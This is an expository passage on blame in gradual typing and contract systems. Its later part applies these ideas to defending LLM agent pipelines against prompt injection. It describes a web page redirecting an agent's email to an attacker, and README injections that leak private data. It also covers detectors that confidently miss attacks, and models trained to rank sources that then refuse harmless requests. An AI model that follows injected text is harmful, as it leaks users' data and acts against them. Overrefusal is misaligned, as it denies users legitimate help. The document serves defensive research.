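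Greenman, Felleisen and Dimoulas use complete monitoring to capture this difference. As with contracts, they label values with their owners and require each value to have a single owner. A value that crosses a boundary without a full check or a wrapper gains a second owner.

They proved that Natural meets this requirement and Transient does not. Transient doesn't wrap a typed function when it passes into untyped code, so its old and new owners share it. In their model, every program that stops with an error under Transient also does so under Natural, but Natural stops some programs that Transient lets run.

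The ownership labels also provide an independent standard for judging blame. Each boundary in an error message has a sender, the component that passed the value across. Blame is sound if every sender in the message is among the failing value's owners, and complete if the message includes all of those owners. Natural's blame is sound and complete, and its error messages always contain exactly one boundary. Transient's blame is neither sound nor complete, and the two failures have different causes.

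First, Transient can blame irrelevant modules. Suppose module A exports a function to modules B and C. All calls in B return correct results, but a call in C returns a value of the wrong type. Transient blames A's boundaries with both B and C. The two modules hold the same function, and the map has only one entry for it, so Transient can't distinguish the two routes.

Second, Transient can miss responsible modules. In the paper's example, untyped code passes a function f to a second function, which returns f unchanged but declares a new type for it. Transient doesn't update its map because this call happens in untyped code. When typed code later uses f at the new type and the check fails, the error omits the two modules that the second function came through, even though they gave f the type that led to the failure. The paper suggests that a mixed language can't have complete blame without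 control over untyped code.

These verdicts depend on a standard that follows each value's path through the program. The paper also proves that Transient's blame is sound under a looser standard, which merges all the paths of a shared value. It leaves open whether the looser standard would be useful to developers.

They also designed a compromise called Amnesic, which performs the same checks as Transient but attaches to each value a record of the boundaries it has crossed. This provenance record makes blame sound and complete even though the language doesn't check every crossing. Amnesic exists only as a mathematical model. Its records can grow without limit, and a practical language can't attach one to every plain integer. They expect that a real implementation would have to drop some records and so would miss some responsible modules.

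| Approach | Type soundness | Checks every crossing | Blames only relevant boundaries | Blames all relevant boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transient | Outermost shape only | No | No | No |
| Amnesic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Erasure | No | No | Yes, because it blames none | No |

### Why industrial languages erase types

Erasure offers the fewest guarantees, but it is by far the most popular approach. Greenman and colleagues list TypeScript, Flow, Hack and several Python type checkers among the systems that use it. These systems don't assign blame for type errors at run time because they have no types left to check.

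Untyped JavaScript can call a typed Flow function that adds 1 to a number and pass the function itself as the argument. The program keeps running, and the function returns a string because JavaScript's plus sign also joins text.

One reason for erasing types is speed. Natural's wrappers slow programs down when values cross boundaries often, and Transient's checks also add up. Roberts, Marr and colleagues (2018) note in *Transient Typechecks are (Almost) Free* that a program usually slows down in proportion to the number of such checks, which discourages programmers from adding types. They also found that a just-in-time compiler, which optimises code while it runs, can remove nearly all of this slowdown. But blame adds further overhead, which Lazarek and colleagues found can be huge in Transient.

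Wrappers can also change what a program does. JavaScript code can test whether two references point to the same object, and a wrapped object is not the same as the original. Wadler ran into this problem in a Microsoft-funded project to generate wrappers for JavaScript libraries from TypeScript's type declarations. The wrappers were supposed to report whether the library or its client had broken the declared types. TypeScript itself does not check that the libraries match these declarations.

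TypeScript's designers also had a different goal. According to Wadler, they wanted types to make programming tools more helpful, for example by listing the operations available at a given point in the code, and did not aim for soundness. Erasure is enough for this goal, is simple to implement, and makes performance predictable.

Some industrial languages do check types at run time. Sorbet, which adds types to Ruby, can check the arguments and results of method calls. C# and Dart 2 take a fourth approach, called Concrete, in which every value carries a full description of its type. This makes checks fast but strictly limits what untyped code can do. C# has a dynamic type with automatic casts, but these don't wrap functions, so programmers have to write the wrappers by hand.

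Researchers have mostly built blame into their languages, while companies have mostly left it out. Lazarek and colleagues observed in 2021 that neither group had offered evidence on whether blame helps working programmers.

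## Does blame lead programmers to the faulty component?

Even when a contract system assigns blame correctly, the bug may be outside the blamed component. In 2020, Lazarek's group at Northwestern University began testing whether blame helps programmers find the bug. *Does Blame Shifting Work?* (Lazarek, King and colleagues, 2020) notes that papers on contracts had long made this claim without systematic evidence.

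That experiment and two later ones used programs with planted mistakes. Following the blame usually led to the mistake, but its advantage over an ordinary error message depended heavily on where the mistake was.

### An algorithm in place of a programmer

A programmer who finds nothing wrong with the blamed component usually tightens the contracts on the values it receives and runs the program again. If one of those values was already bad, the system now blames the component that supplied it, as with the contract on the summarising agent in the mail example.

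The 2020 paper illustrates the process with a program that lists prime numbers. It has three components:

- *sift* removes all multiples of a given number from a list;
- *sieve* applies *sift* again and again, once for each number it keeps;
- *primes* runs *sieve* on the numbers from 2 upwards.

A planted bug makes *sift* remove the wrong numbers, so the second "prime" is 4. The search then goes as follows.

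1. At first only *primes* has a strict contract, which requires every number in its list to be prime. The 4 fails this test, and the system blames *primes*.
2. The programmer finds no mistake in *primes* and gives *sieve* a strict contract, under which no number in its output may be divisible by an earlier one. The system now blames *sieve*.
3. *sieve* is also fine, so the programmer gives *sift* a contract that forbids multiples of the number it was meant to remove. The system blames *sift*, which contains the bug.

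The new contract must be precise enough to detect the problem. If the programmer had only required *sieve* to return integers, the blame would have stayed on *primes*, because 4 is an integer.

An algorithm can carry out these steps thousands of times on different programs. It tightens the contracts on the component that each message blames, reruns the program and repeats this until the blame no longer changes. In 2021 Lazarek and colleagues named this simulated person the rational programmer, after the idealised actors in economic models. It acts only on the information available.

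### Seven programs with planted bugs

The 2020 experiment used seven Racket programs, including a version of the game Snake and a system that answers questions about Boston's public transport. The researchers planted bugs with small edits, such as swapping plus and minus or reversing a condition. They treated each top-level definition as a component and wrote three contracts for it. The loosest contract accepted anything, the middle one checked types, and the strictest described the component's expected behaviour as precisely as Racket's contract language allowed.

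A program with n components therefore has 3ⁿ possible combinations of contracts. For the largest program, with 59 components, that is about 1.4 × 10²⁸. A single run could take ten minutes or more, so the researchers tested a random sample of combinations that produced a contract error. Starting from each one, the algorithm followed the blame and produced a trail of blamed components.

They tested two hypotheses:

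- **Blame Trail**: every trail ends at the component with the bug.
- **Search Progress**: the blame never moves further from the bug along the way.

They measured the distance between the faulty component and the blamed one by recording which components had passed on or influenced the bad value, then counting the steps between the two.

| Program | Components | Trails | Trails that ended at the wrong component | Trails that moved away from the bug |
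|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon | 59 | 3,728 | 276 | 0 |
| Forth | 27 | 8,920 | 0 | 0 |
| KCFA | 31 | 6,547 | 0 | 3 |
| MBTA | 39 | 5,999 | 0 | 0 |
| Morsecode | 31 | 6,011 | 0 | 0 |
| Sieve | 10 | 2,658 | 0 | 0 |
| Snake | 30 | 9,882 | 0 | 0 |

Fewer than 1% of the 43,745 trails ended at the wrong component, and all of those were in Dungeon. In slides for a talk on the paper, Lazarek and colleagues answer the question with "mostly". But every trail started from a contract error, so the experiment does not measure how often contracts miss a bug.

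The three trails in KCFA reached the bug. The paper's abstract warns of a detour for the programmer, but its analysis attributes these cases to how it measured distance. A contract's own code sometimes inspected a value and triggered another contract, but the record of the value's path omitted these inspections, so blame on the faulty component itself could count as further from the bug than blame on a neighbour.

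KCFA also showed that a contract can change the behaviour of the program it checks. Some contracts tested whether a value belonged to a set. This test can make Racket give the value an identifying number, which can affect the order in which the program later goes through a set. The researchers had to replace Racket's data structures with versions that don't depend on these numbers. *Contracts and Effects* (Moy, 2025) explains that running a contract can have side effects because programmers write contracts in essentially ordinary code.

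### The bug that no available contract could describe

Dungeon generates floor maps for a role-playing game. Its components take numbers from a shared sequence, and the program works properly only if they do so in the right order. All 276 failed trails came from bugs that changed this order.

The paper reduces the problem to a sequence of four numbers: 1, 2, 3 and 30. One function takes two numbers from the sequence, and then another takes one. Both pass their numbers to a third function, whose contract requires each number to be at most 10. In the correct program, the first function takes 1 and 2, the second takes 3, and every check passes.

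The planted bug makes the first function take three numbers. Each is small, so no check fails. The second function then receives 30, passes it on and gets the blame.

Tighter contracts on the values don't move the blame to the first function, because it passed on only acceptable numbers, and 30 is a legitimate part of the sequence. The mistake was one extra call, and its only effect was to change the program's position in the sequence, which is hidden state. Racket's contract language had no direct way to limit the number of calls. A programmer could have written contracts that kept a shared count, but the experiment did not include any.

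Software often has rules about the order or number of calls, such as not reading from a file after closing it. Agents that share a memory could run into the same difficulty, because one agent's mistake might show up only when another agent reads what the first one stored.

*Trace contracts* (Moy and Felleisen, 2023) extended contracts to cover such rules. In *Trace Contracts*, the documentation for the Racket package, Moy calls an ordinary contract "memoryless". A trace contract instead collects the values that pass through a series of calls and returns, and tests the sequence as a whole. Moy and Felleisen also designed a compiler that translates trace contracts into ordinary ones, and proved the translation correct.

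In the small version of Dungeon, a trace contract could allow the first function to take at most two numbers. The third call would then break the contract, and the system could blame the function that made that call. The programmer would still have to know the rule and write it down. Researchers would have to rerun the experiment to find out how many of the 276 trails this would correct.

### Mistakes in code

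The 2020 experiment could not separate the value of blame from the value of the checks, as Lazarek and colleagues themselves pointed out a year later. A failed check stops the program early, and the stack trace at that moment might lead to the bug just as well as blame does.

Their 2021 experiment therefore gave the rational programmer several modes. In a blame mode, the algorithm follows the blame, while in an exception mode it ignores the blame and goes to the first untyped module in the stack trace. The experiment also used gradual typing instead of handwritten contracts, so it could compare Natural, which makes full checks, Transient, which makes shallow checks, and Erasure, which has only the language's built-in safety checks.

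With gradual typing, the algorithm adds types to the blamed module instead of tightening a contract. If the types are right, the blame theorem rules out blaming the typed side of a boundary. Either the type checker rejects the newly typed module, which reveals the mistake, or the next run should blame another module.

In the paper's example, a typed main module requires a result no greater than 0. It calls a module named *layer*, which calls a function in *server* and multiplies the result by 4. That function flips the sign of its input, so an input of −10 gives a result of 40. Natural blames *layer*. The algorithm adds types to *layer*, the type checker accepts them, and Natural blames *server* on the next run. When the algorithm adds types to *server*, the type checker rejects the function because flipping a number's sign doesn't guarantee a result of 0 or less.

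The researchers planted 16 kinds of mistakes in ten programs, the longest more than 7,000 lines. They selected 752 faulty versions and tried each with 96 random choices of which modules had types, producing 72,192 debugging scenarios.

| Comparison | Scenarios in which only the first mode found the mistake |
|---|---|
| Natural blame against Natural stack traces | About 11% |
| Natural blame against Erasure | Almost 12% |
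| Transient blame against Erasure | Almost 9% |
| Natural blame against Transient blame | About 4% |

Blame helped, but in most scenarios the algorithm found the mistake without it. Natural's more precise blame had only a small advantage over Transient's. Transient often blames several boundaries at once, and following the first entry in its list worked about as well as following the last.

These comparisons are more reliable than the paper's overall success rates. The text gives success rates of 85–90% for all the blame modes, but its count of 1,748 failures for Natural implies about 98%.

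Blame did not make the search shorter either. Most successful searches required adding types to just one module, whether or not the algorithm used blame. Transient's blame also slowed programs down, by a factor of 133 on average in the Racket version and 560 in the worst case.

The experiment may have understated the value of blame because it included only mistakes that caused a run-time error under Erasure. The algorithm therefore always had an error message to start from, even without type checks. When the researchers ran a smaller test on three of the programs and included any mistake that caused an error under Natural, early results suggested that Natural blame might be much more useful than the alternatives.

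### Mistakes in the declared types

All the types in the 2021 experiment were correct, but declared types can be wrong, as in the adapter for Racket's net/url library. Several research groups have also catalogued mistakes in DefinitelyTyped, a public collection where TypeScript users share type declarations for thousands of JavaScript libraries.

*How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types, Part 2* (Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues, 2023) planted mistakes in such declarations and left the library code alone. For example, some edits swapped the types of two arguments, and others replaced a type with one that accepts anything. The researchers also added adapter code so that each library's clients behaved as if their programmers had believed the wrong declaration. They tested each of 294 faulty declarations with 100 choices of which modules were typed, giving 29,400 scenarios.

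| Information the algorithm followed | Scenarios in which it found the mistake |
|---|---|
| Natural blame | Nearly 90% |
| Transient blame | Nearly 70% |
| Erasure stack traces | Just under 65% |
| Transient stack traces | Slightly fewer than Erasure |
| Natural stack traces | About 45% |

Natural was the best approach with blame and the worst without it. Its checks detect a bad value early, often just as the value passes from the library to a client. The stack trace at that point is likely to list only client modules, but the mismatch is between the declaration and the library. In about 11,500 scenarios, Natural detected the mismatch but the stack trace contained nothing the algorithm could use. Blame avoids this problem because the wrapper records the boundary where the value came in.

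In one of the paper's examples, a library function's declared return type is a list of hash tables, but the function returns a list of association lists.

- Natural blames the boundary between the declaration and the library, and the algorithm finds the mismatch as soon as it adds types to the library.
- Transient first blames a boundary between two client modules. The algorithm adds types to the untyped one, and the second run blames the right boundary.
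- Under Erasure, the program crashes in a client module. The stack trace lists only client modules, and adding types to them changes nothing, so the algorithm gets stuck.

The paper suggests that programmers use Erasure in finished software and switch to Natural with blame, where available, to track down a mistake. This avoids Natural's slowdown in normal use. The approach works only if mistakes cause visible errors under Erasure, as most did. In about 1,200 of the 29,400 scenarios, the program finished without an error and probably gave wrong results.

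### Why the two studies found different results

The most likely reason is the location of the mistake. In 2021 the faulty module was ordinary code, and the stack trace often led to it. In 2023 the code on both sides did what its programmer intended, and the mistake was in the declaration between them. A crash in a client then reveals little about the cause. (A wrong contract on an agent's tool would be a mistake of this second kind.)

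The two studies also selected their mistakes differently. The 2021 study kept only mistakes that caused an error under Erasure, while the 2023 study kept those that Natural detected, so each selection favoured the semantics it was based on.

The second selection rule probably explains only a small part of Natural's lead of about 25 percentage points over Erasure in 2023. Erasure failed in about 8,700 scenarios because the stack trace was unhelpful, compared with about 1,200 where no error appeared. Leaving out those 1,200 would raise Erasure's success rate by about three points.

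### What simulated programmers can show

A rational programmer can test whether error messages contain enough information to locate a mistake when followed consistently. It can do this in tens of thousands of scenarios, far more than a study with human volunteers could cover. But real programmers guess and take shortcuts. The 2021 paper reports that its own authors also deviate from the strategy, and that this often leads them to dead ends.

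The simulation also makes some parts of the job easier than in practice. The algorithm has a typed version of every module, while a programmer would have to work out the types. The algorithm can also add types to a library that, in practice, might belong to someone else. Each program has one planted mistake in a known place, but Lazarek and colleagues acknowledge that many real faults can't be traced to a single location.

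The programs in the two gradual typing studies are also deterministic, so if the blame moves after the algorithm adds types, the new types must be the reason. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so if blame moved between two runs of an agent pipeline, an engineer couldn't be sure that a tighter contract was the cause.

There is little evidence from human programmers. According to the 2021 paper, interviews from Tunnell Wilson and colleagues' 2018 user study of gradual typing suggest that programmers prefer Natural's run-time checks, but this preference doesn't show that blame is useful. In 2023 Lazarek and colleagues still left open whether real programmers benefit from blame as the simulated ones do.

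## How far can untrusted text be treated like untyped code?

An agent pipeline mixes trusted requests with untrusted web pages and tool results, much as a gradually typed program mixes typed and untyped modules. Fan and colleagues credit gradual typing and higher-order contracts as an inspiration for PACT, a defence that checks agents' tool calls.

An integrity label records how much trust a value's sources deserve and stays with the value as the program uses it. Endorsement is an explicit step that raises the trust given to a value.

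| Gradual typing | Agent pipeline | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Typed module | Trusted source of instructions, such as the user | A type checker has analysed the module, but nothing has analysed the request |
| Untyped module | Web page or tool result | The page may have a hostile author |
| Cast | Endorsement | A cast tests a value, while an endorsement changes its standing |
| Wrapper | Integrity label | A wrapper intercepts calls, while a label only records something for other software to check |
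| Failed check | Blocked action | A failed cast stops the program, while an agent can often carry on and try something else |

The analogy is weakest between casts and endorsements. A cast from Dyn to Int can inspect the value to check that it is an integer. But the wording of a sentence doesn't show whether its author is allowed to give instructions, so an endorsement has to rely on something outside the text, such as the user's confirmation or a rule the developer wrote in advance.

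In LLMbda, a small formal language for agents, every value has a label and endorsement is a visible operation (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026, *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*). A reviewer can therefore search a program for each place where it raises trust.

### A contract for the mail example

In the notation used earlier for f and g, the mail tool could have this contract, where × separates two arguments:

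send : address[named by the user] × text → receipt[for that address]

The part before the arrow binds the planner, which calls the tool. The part after it binds the mail tool.

| Condition | Party it binds | What happens in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient is an address the user named | Planner | The check fails and the system blames the planner |
| The body is text | Planner | The check passes |
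| The message goes to that address and no other | Mail tool | The tool never runs |

Neither half binds the page's author. A developer could also put a contract on the first boundary, requiring that pages contain no instructions for agents. If a page broke that contract, the error message would include the label "web page". But the label would be of little use against an attacker, who wrote the instructions on purpose and has no bug to fix.

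Requirements are more useful when placed on the components that handle the page. The browser tool could be required to mark everything it fetches as untrusted, and the planner could be required to keep marked text out of the recipient field. If either requirement were violated, the blame would fall on a component that has a developer responsible for it.

The phrase "named by the user" also needs a precise definition. Suppose the user writes, "Email the summary to Ana, but don't tell Ben yet," and gives both addresses. A test that checks only whether the recipient's address appears in the request would accept Ben's, so a page could still redirect the mail to him. The contract has to specify which address the user chose as the recipient, and someone has to extract that choice from an ordinary sentence.

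### Why text resembles a function

A contract system can't judge proc when it arrives at g, so it tests the plain values that proc later receives and returns.

Text that might steer an agent is similar. The effect of the sentence added to the web page depends on which model reads it, what else is in the conversation and which tools the model can call. If only the summarising agent read it, and that agent had no tools, the worst result would be a bad summary, whereas the planner could redirect the mail if it read the same sentence.

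A check can therefore wait until the text has contributed to a concrete value, such as a recipient, a command or a file path. The string comparison at the mail tool works this way.

The even-odd rule sensibly makes a planner responsible for how it uses a page it receives, just as g is responsible for the arguments it passes to proc.

Delayed checks also have the same limits in both settings. For example, they cover only what the contract mentions. If the page causes the summarising agent to write something false, a check of the mail tool's contract won't detect it, because the contract allows any text in the body.

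### Where the resemblance ends

A number is an integer no matter who supplied it or what happens to it next. Whether a sentence is an instruction depends on both. Bappy and colleagues express the missing boundary in pipelines as

C_data ∩ C_instr = ∅,

where C_data is the text that came from outside and C_instr is the text of the operator's instructions. The formula requires that no text belong to both sets. But it sorts text by origin, so a program that sees only the words can't test it.

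*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which outside text is supposed to direct the agent. A README file explains how to install a piece of software, and a user who asks an agent to install it wants the agent to follow those instructions. The researchers took real README files and added instructions that would leak private data. A commercial agent carried them out in up to 85% of trials. None of the 15 people in a user study noticed the added instructions. The researchers also tested 12 rule-based and 6 model-based defences, and neither group detected the instructions reliably without too many false alarms.

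A second difference is that a model's output does not inherit wrappers from its inputs. The wrapper on proc stays in place, but the summarising agent writes a new string, so the summary has no mark from the page unless software outside the model copies it over.

Even a wrapper that survived would have little to intercept. A wrapper around a function can detect each call to it. When a model processes text, no separate event marks the point where it starts following instructions in that text, so the first thing ordinary software can observe is the resulting tool call.

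The supplier may also be an adversary. The blame theorem still holds, because it doesn't assume that untyped code is benign. As long as the language provides no way to bypass the casts, hostile untyped code can't shift the blame to the more precisely typed side.

Hostile intent matters more for mistakes that the checks don't cover. The few searches that failed in the 2020 experiment involved a kind of bug that the available contracts couldn't describe. The researchers planted their bugs without trying to defeat the contracts, but an attacker would look for mistakes that the contracts miss. A failure rate measured on ordinary bugs is therefore weak evidence about attacks.

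Two popular defences try to avoid these difficulties without tracking where text came from. One tests the text before the agent reads it, and the other trains the model to give less weight to untrusted sources.

### Testing the text with a detector

An injection detector is a program, usually a language model, that reads text and estimates whether it contains an injection. It is like a contract that tests a simple condition as soon as a value arrives.

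*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models as injection detectors. Its dataset has 38,675 pairs of web pages, each pair differing only in whether the page contains an injection. Most of the injections came from real websites that a deployed browser agent had read. The table gives some of the results for pages in HTML. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses attacks or flags clean pages.

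| Detector | F1 | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 1.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 14.32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 20.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 | 25.32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 4.03% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.76 | 1.41% |

BrowseSafe-Guard is a small model trained for this task, while the others are general models that received a prompt. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models. But the researchers trained it on other pages from the same collection, which probably gave it an advantage. Its results also depended on the page format. When it read the same pages in Markdown, a simpler text format, it flagged 7.40% of the clean ones.

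False alarms matter more in practice than these scores suggest, because half of the test pages contained an injection. If only one page in a thousand did, then at the rates above, GPT-6 Astra would flag roughly 150 clean pages for every attacked page it caught, and BrowseSafe-Guard would flag about 14. A contract system that stopped at every flag would mostly stop legitimate work and blame clean pages.

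Retraining a detector on the attacks it misses can make false alarms more common. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) retrained an existing detector on a set of pop-up attacks against two web agents. Retraining cut the attacks' success rate from about 90% to zero, but the detector's false alarms rose from 1.1% of harmless pages for both agents to 38.9% for one and 76.7% for the other. The detector may have learned to recognise pop-ups more than injections.

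Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found a related problem in three publicly released detectors. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in a standard test set, then applied the same threshold to other kinds of attack. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the attack.

The detectors were also almost certain when they were wrong. Biswas measured this with a score called severity:

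S = (1/|M|) Σ (1 − pᵢ)

Here M is the set of missed attacks, |M| is the number of them, and pᵢ is the probability of attack that the detector gave to missed attack i. If the detector had nearly flagged the attacks it missed, S would be well below 1. S was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever Biswas could estimate it, so sending a person only the cases the detector was unsure about would have caught few of the missed attacks.

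The usual measure of calibration can hide confident misses because it averages over all texts. If a detector confidently misses m attacks among N texts, the misses add at most m/N to the average error, which is close to zero when attacks are rare. One of the detectors had an error of 0.06 on all texts and 0.91 on the attacks alone.

In a further experiment, Biswas varied the wording of the injected instruction and whether it stood alone or inside a document. The detectors had missed injections because they responded to harmful-sounding content and largely ignored whether a document contained instructions aimed at its reader. An injected request to reply in another language sounds harmless, but it still takes control away from the user. The polite request on the page in the mail example, which just gives an address for summaries, also sounds harmless.

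Detectors perform much worse against attackers who can revise an injection after each failure. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) notes that the defences that remain effective tend to rely on properties an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from.

A model that can detect an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues also gave 15 of the models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages. In 74.15% of cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had identified the page as an attack when asked in a separate test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5. Recognising an injection and ignoring it during a task seem to be partly separate abilities, and some research focuses on the second.

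### Training the model to rank its sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argued that models were vulnerable because they gave much the same priority to a developer's instructions and a stranger's text. It proposed a fixed order of priority, with the developer's system message first, the user's messages next and tool results last.

Under their scheme, a model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. A user who tells a car salesman bot to speak Spanish should get Spanish, but a user who tells it to become a gardening helper should not get gardening advice. To teach this, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example:

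- For instructions that fit, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
- For instructions that don't fit, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them.

They put every instruction that appeared in web results into the second group. This simplification would suit the mail example, but it also rules out following instructions in a legitimate README file. Training improved resistance to system message extraction by 63% and resistance to jailbreaks, which the training hadn't included, by over 30%. The trained models also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

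OpenAI has since added a rank for developers below the system message. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the newer order as a rule about sets of responses. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that role i would accept, starting with the highest rank:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Each role can narrow the choice further, unless that would leave no options. A higher role's instruction therefore overrides a lower role's only when the two conflict.

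A rule that applies only when instructions conflict is weaker than a rule about authority. Suppose the web page contains a request to send its author an extra copy of the summary. The planner could follow both the user's instruction and the page's by sending two emails. Since the instructions don't conflict, the rule taken literally would have it send both. OpenAI clearly doesn't intend this, since its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) says that a model should ignore malicious instructions in a tool's output. But the model then has to judge what is malicious as well as what conflicts. Enforcing the contract on the mail tool requires no such judgment, because the user never chose the second email's recipient.

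IH-Challenge is a set of simple training tasks built around this order. Each task has a high-ranked instruction, such as a requirement to answer only yes or no, and a short program that checks whether the answer complies. A second model writes low-ranked messages meant to make the model in training break that instruction, and revises them through testing. The model in training gets a reward when it follows the high-ranked instruction.

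The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini in this way, with these results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Success rate of human attackers | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Robustness on OpenAI's internal injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Robustness on CyberSecEval 2, a public injection test | 88% | 91% |
| Chat answers that won against the older model o1 | 71% | 66% |

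The test with human attackers was the most demanding of these, because the 127 paid workers could refine each attempt and earned a bonus for success. Their success rate fell to 7.1% when the model also reviewed its own answers for violations. The internal injection test used a fixed set of attacks, so the model's perfect score there doesn't mean that it resists every injection.

Chat quality fell only slightly. To avoid a larger loss, the researchers included a group of tasks that penalized the model for refusing harmless requests that looked forbidden. Without those tasks, the model became slightly more robust, but its helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

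In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) found a type of conflict missing from earlier training sets. They wrote 9,544 examples in which two instructions each apply to the message that contains the other. For instance, the system message could contain an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user's message contains an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The model should put the user's message inside the tags without following the instruction in it.

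The paper compares the high-ranked instruction to a function and the low-ranked one to its argument. Outside text resembles a function because it might change what the model does, and the training tries to make the model treat it as plain data. The main measure was a model's performance when instructions conflict divided by its performance when they don't. It rose by 34.3 percentage points for one small open model and 19.4 for another. The researchers didn't test attacks designed against the trained models.

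Many models still don't follow the order consistently. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models with conflicting instructions, separately varying where an instruction appeared, its chat role and the source named in its text label.

Position strongly affected which text the models followed. Among replies that followed one of two conflicting lines, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% did when they were in separate messages. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the operator's policy prevailed less often in the system role than as labelled text in a user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points across all models.

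OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which were trained on the hierarchy, followed the operator's policy in most conflicts where they took an action. The Qwen models mostly followed the later line when the policy came first. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) similarly found that, of eight models, some favoured the system message, some favoured the user and some showed no effect of the role. These disagreements were about things like formatting and involved no attacker, so they show how well models rank sources under fairly easy conditions.

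Hierarchy training also depends on software to give each piece of text the right role. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes correct labelling as a security requirement, because a model trained on the hierarchy gives more influence to anything with a privileged tag. A pipeline that passes the summarising agent's output to the planner as a user message would mislabel it. This error resembles the one in the net/url example, where the adapter had the wrong type and every later check relied on that false declaration.

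Unlike a contract, training leaves no record of a violation. Whether the model obeys or ignores the added sentence, no check produces an error that identifies the responsible party. In a keyword test by Laddha and colleagues, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. Training can make an attack less likely to succeed, but it is almost no help in finding which component let the attack through.

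### Putting authority under contract

Some programming-language researchers have used contracts to control authority directly. For example, *SHILL* (Moore, Dimoulas and colleagues, 2014) presents a scripting language for running software the user doesn't fully trust.

An ordinary script can open any file its user can open, just by naming it. A Shill script can use a file only if it holds a capability for it, an unforgeable token that grants certain operations on that file. The script gets its capabilities from whoever runs it, and each function it exports has a contract that says which ones it needs. One of the paper's examples searches a directory for images and writes their names to an output file. The contract for the output file is:

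out : file(+append)

This requires the caller to supply a file capability that allows at least appending, and the function to use it only for appending. The function receives a proxy instead of the original capability, much like the wrapper around proc. If the function tries to read the file, the proxy blocks the attempt, and Shill stops the script and reports which part failed to meet its obligations.

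Shill also limits ordinary programs that a script starts, such as a compiler. It can't put proxies inside a compiled program, so it runs the program in a sandbox that allows only the operations covered by the capabilities the program received. An agent's developer is in much the same position with a language model, because they can't control what happens inside the model but can control what its output can affect.

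In the mail example, the planner could receive a capability to send mail only to the colleague. Trusted code would create it from the user's request before the browser tool fetched the page. Even if the planner followed every instruction on the page, it could not send mail to the attacker, because knowing an address would no longer be enough to send mail to it. But the agent also could not handle a request such as "write to the contact address on this page" unless the user endorsed the address first.

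Shill is also designed to handle hostile suppliers, whose scripts are untrustworthy and whose contracts may be too. It relies on the user to read a contract before granting the script any capabilities, because a short contract is easier to understand than the script. A contract that requires permission to send mail to anyone should make the user suspicious.

Capabilities can spread, however, when one component passes them to another. Dimoulas, Moore and colleagues point out in *Declarative Policies for Capability Control* that if a program assembles some of its code as it runs, it may be impossible to work out beforehand where capabilities will end up. A planner that hands pieces of a task to worker models would raise the same question of where capabilities end up.

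In 2016 several of the same researchers tied authority to the context in which a call happens. *Extensible Access Control with Authorization Contracts*, by Moore, Dimoulas and colleagues, gives each running piece of code an authority environment, a record of its current rights. Code can inherit these rights from its caller or keep the rights that were in force when the program created it.

Their main example is a web application in which users edit their own profiles:

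1. The login function keeps the authority of the main program, which is allowed to switch users.
2. After checking a password, it runs the next piece of code with only that user's rights.
3. When that code calls the function that updates a profile, a contract on the function checks whether the current user has authority over that profile.
4. If not, the check fails as a contract violation.

The profile function contains no security code of its own. The code between login and update doesn't have to pass the user's identity along, and untrustworthy code there can't invent one. As in other contract systems, labels identify the module that imposed the contract, the module that provided the function and the client that called it.

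A mail tool usually runs with the user's full authority, whatever prompted the planner to call it. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy when someone without that authority gets it to act on their behalf. A developer could use an authorization contract to reduce the planner's rights after it reads an untrusted page, so that later calls to the mail tool fail unless the user approves them. Enforcing the contract would still require tracking which text had reached the planner.

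### Casts between security labels

Tim Disney and Cormac Flanagan combined gradual typing with security labels in *Gradual Information Flow Typing* (2011). Their small language lets a programmer start with a script that has no security labels and add them gradually. Where a type includes a label, the type checker can rule out some leaks before the program runs. Elsewhere, casts check the labels at run time.

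Unlike an ordinary cast, a cast between labels checks the value's security label. Suppose a function requires public data and receives a number labelled secret. The cast fails because of the label, whatever the number is. For the mail tool, the labels would be "trusted" and "untrusted", and a cast on the recipient would reject the attacker's address regardless of how the text on the page was worded.

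A label test matches the cast in gradual typing better than endorsement does. A cast checks whether a value already has the status an operation requires, while endorsement changes that status. If a program merged the two, every failed check would become an opportunity to raise the value's trust, and a reader couldn't tell a routine test from a decision to make an exception. Garby and colleagues give LLMbda separate operations for testing labels and for endorsing. They also prove that endorsing a value as trustworthy doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

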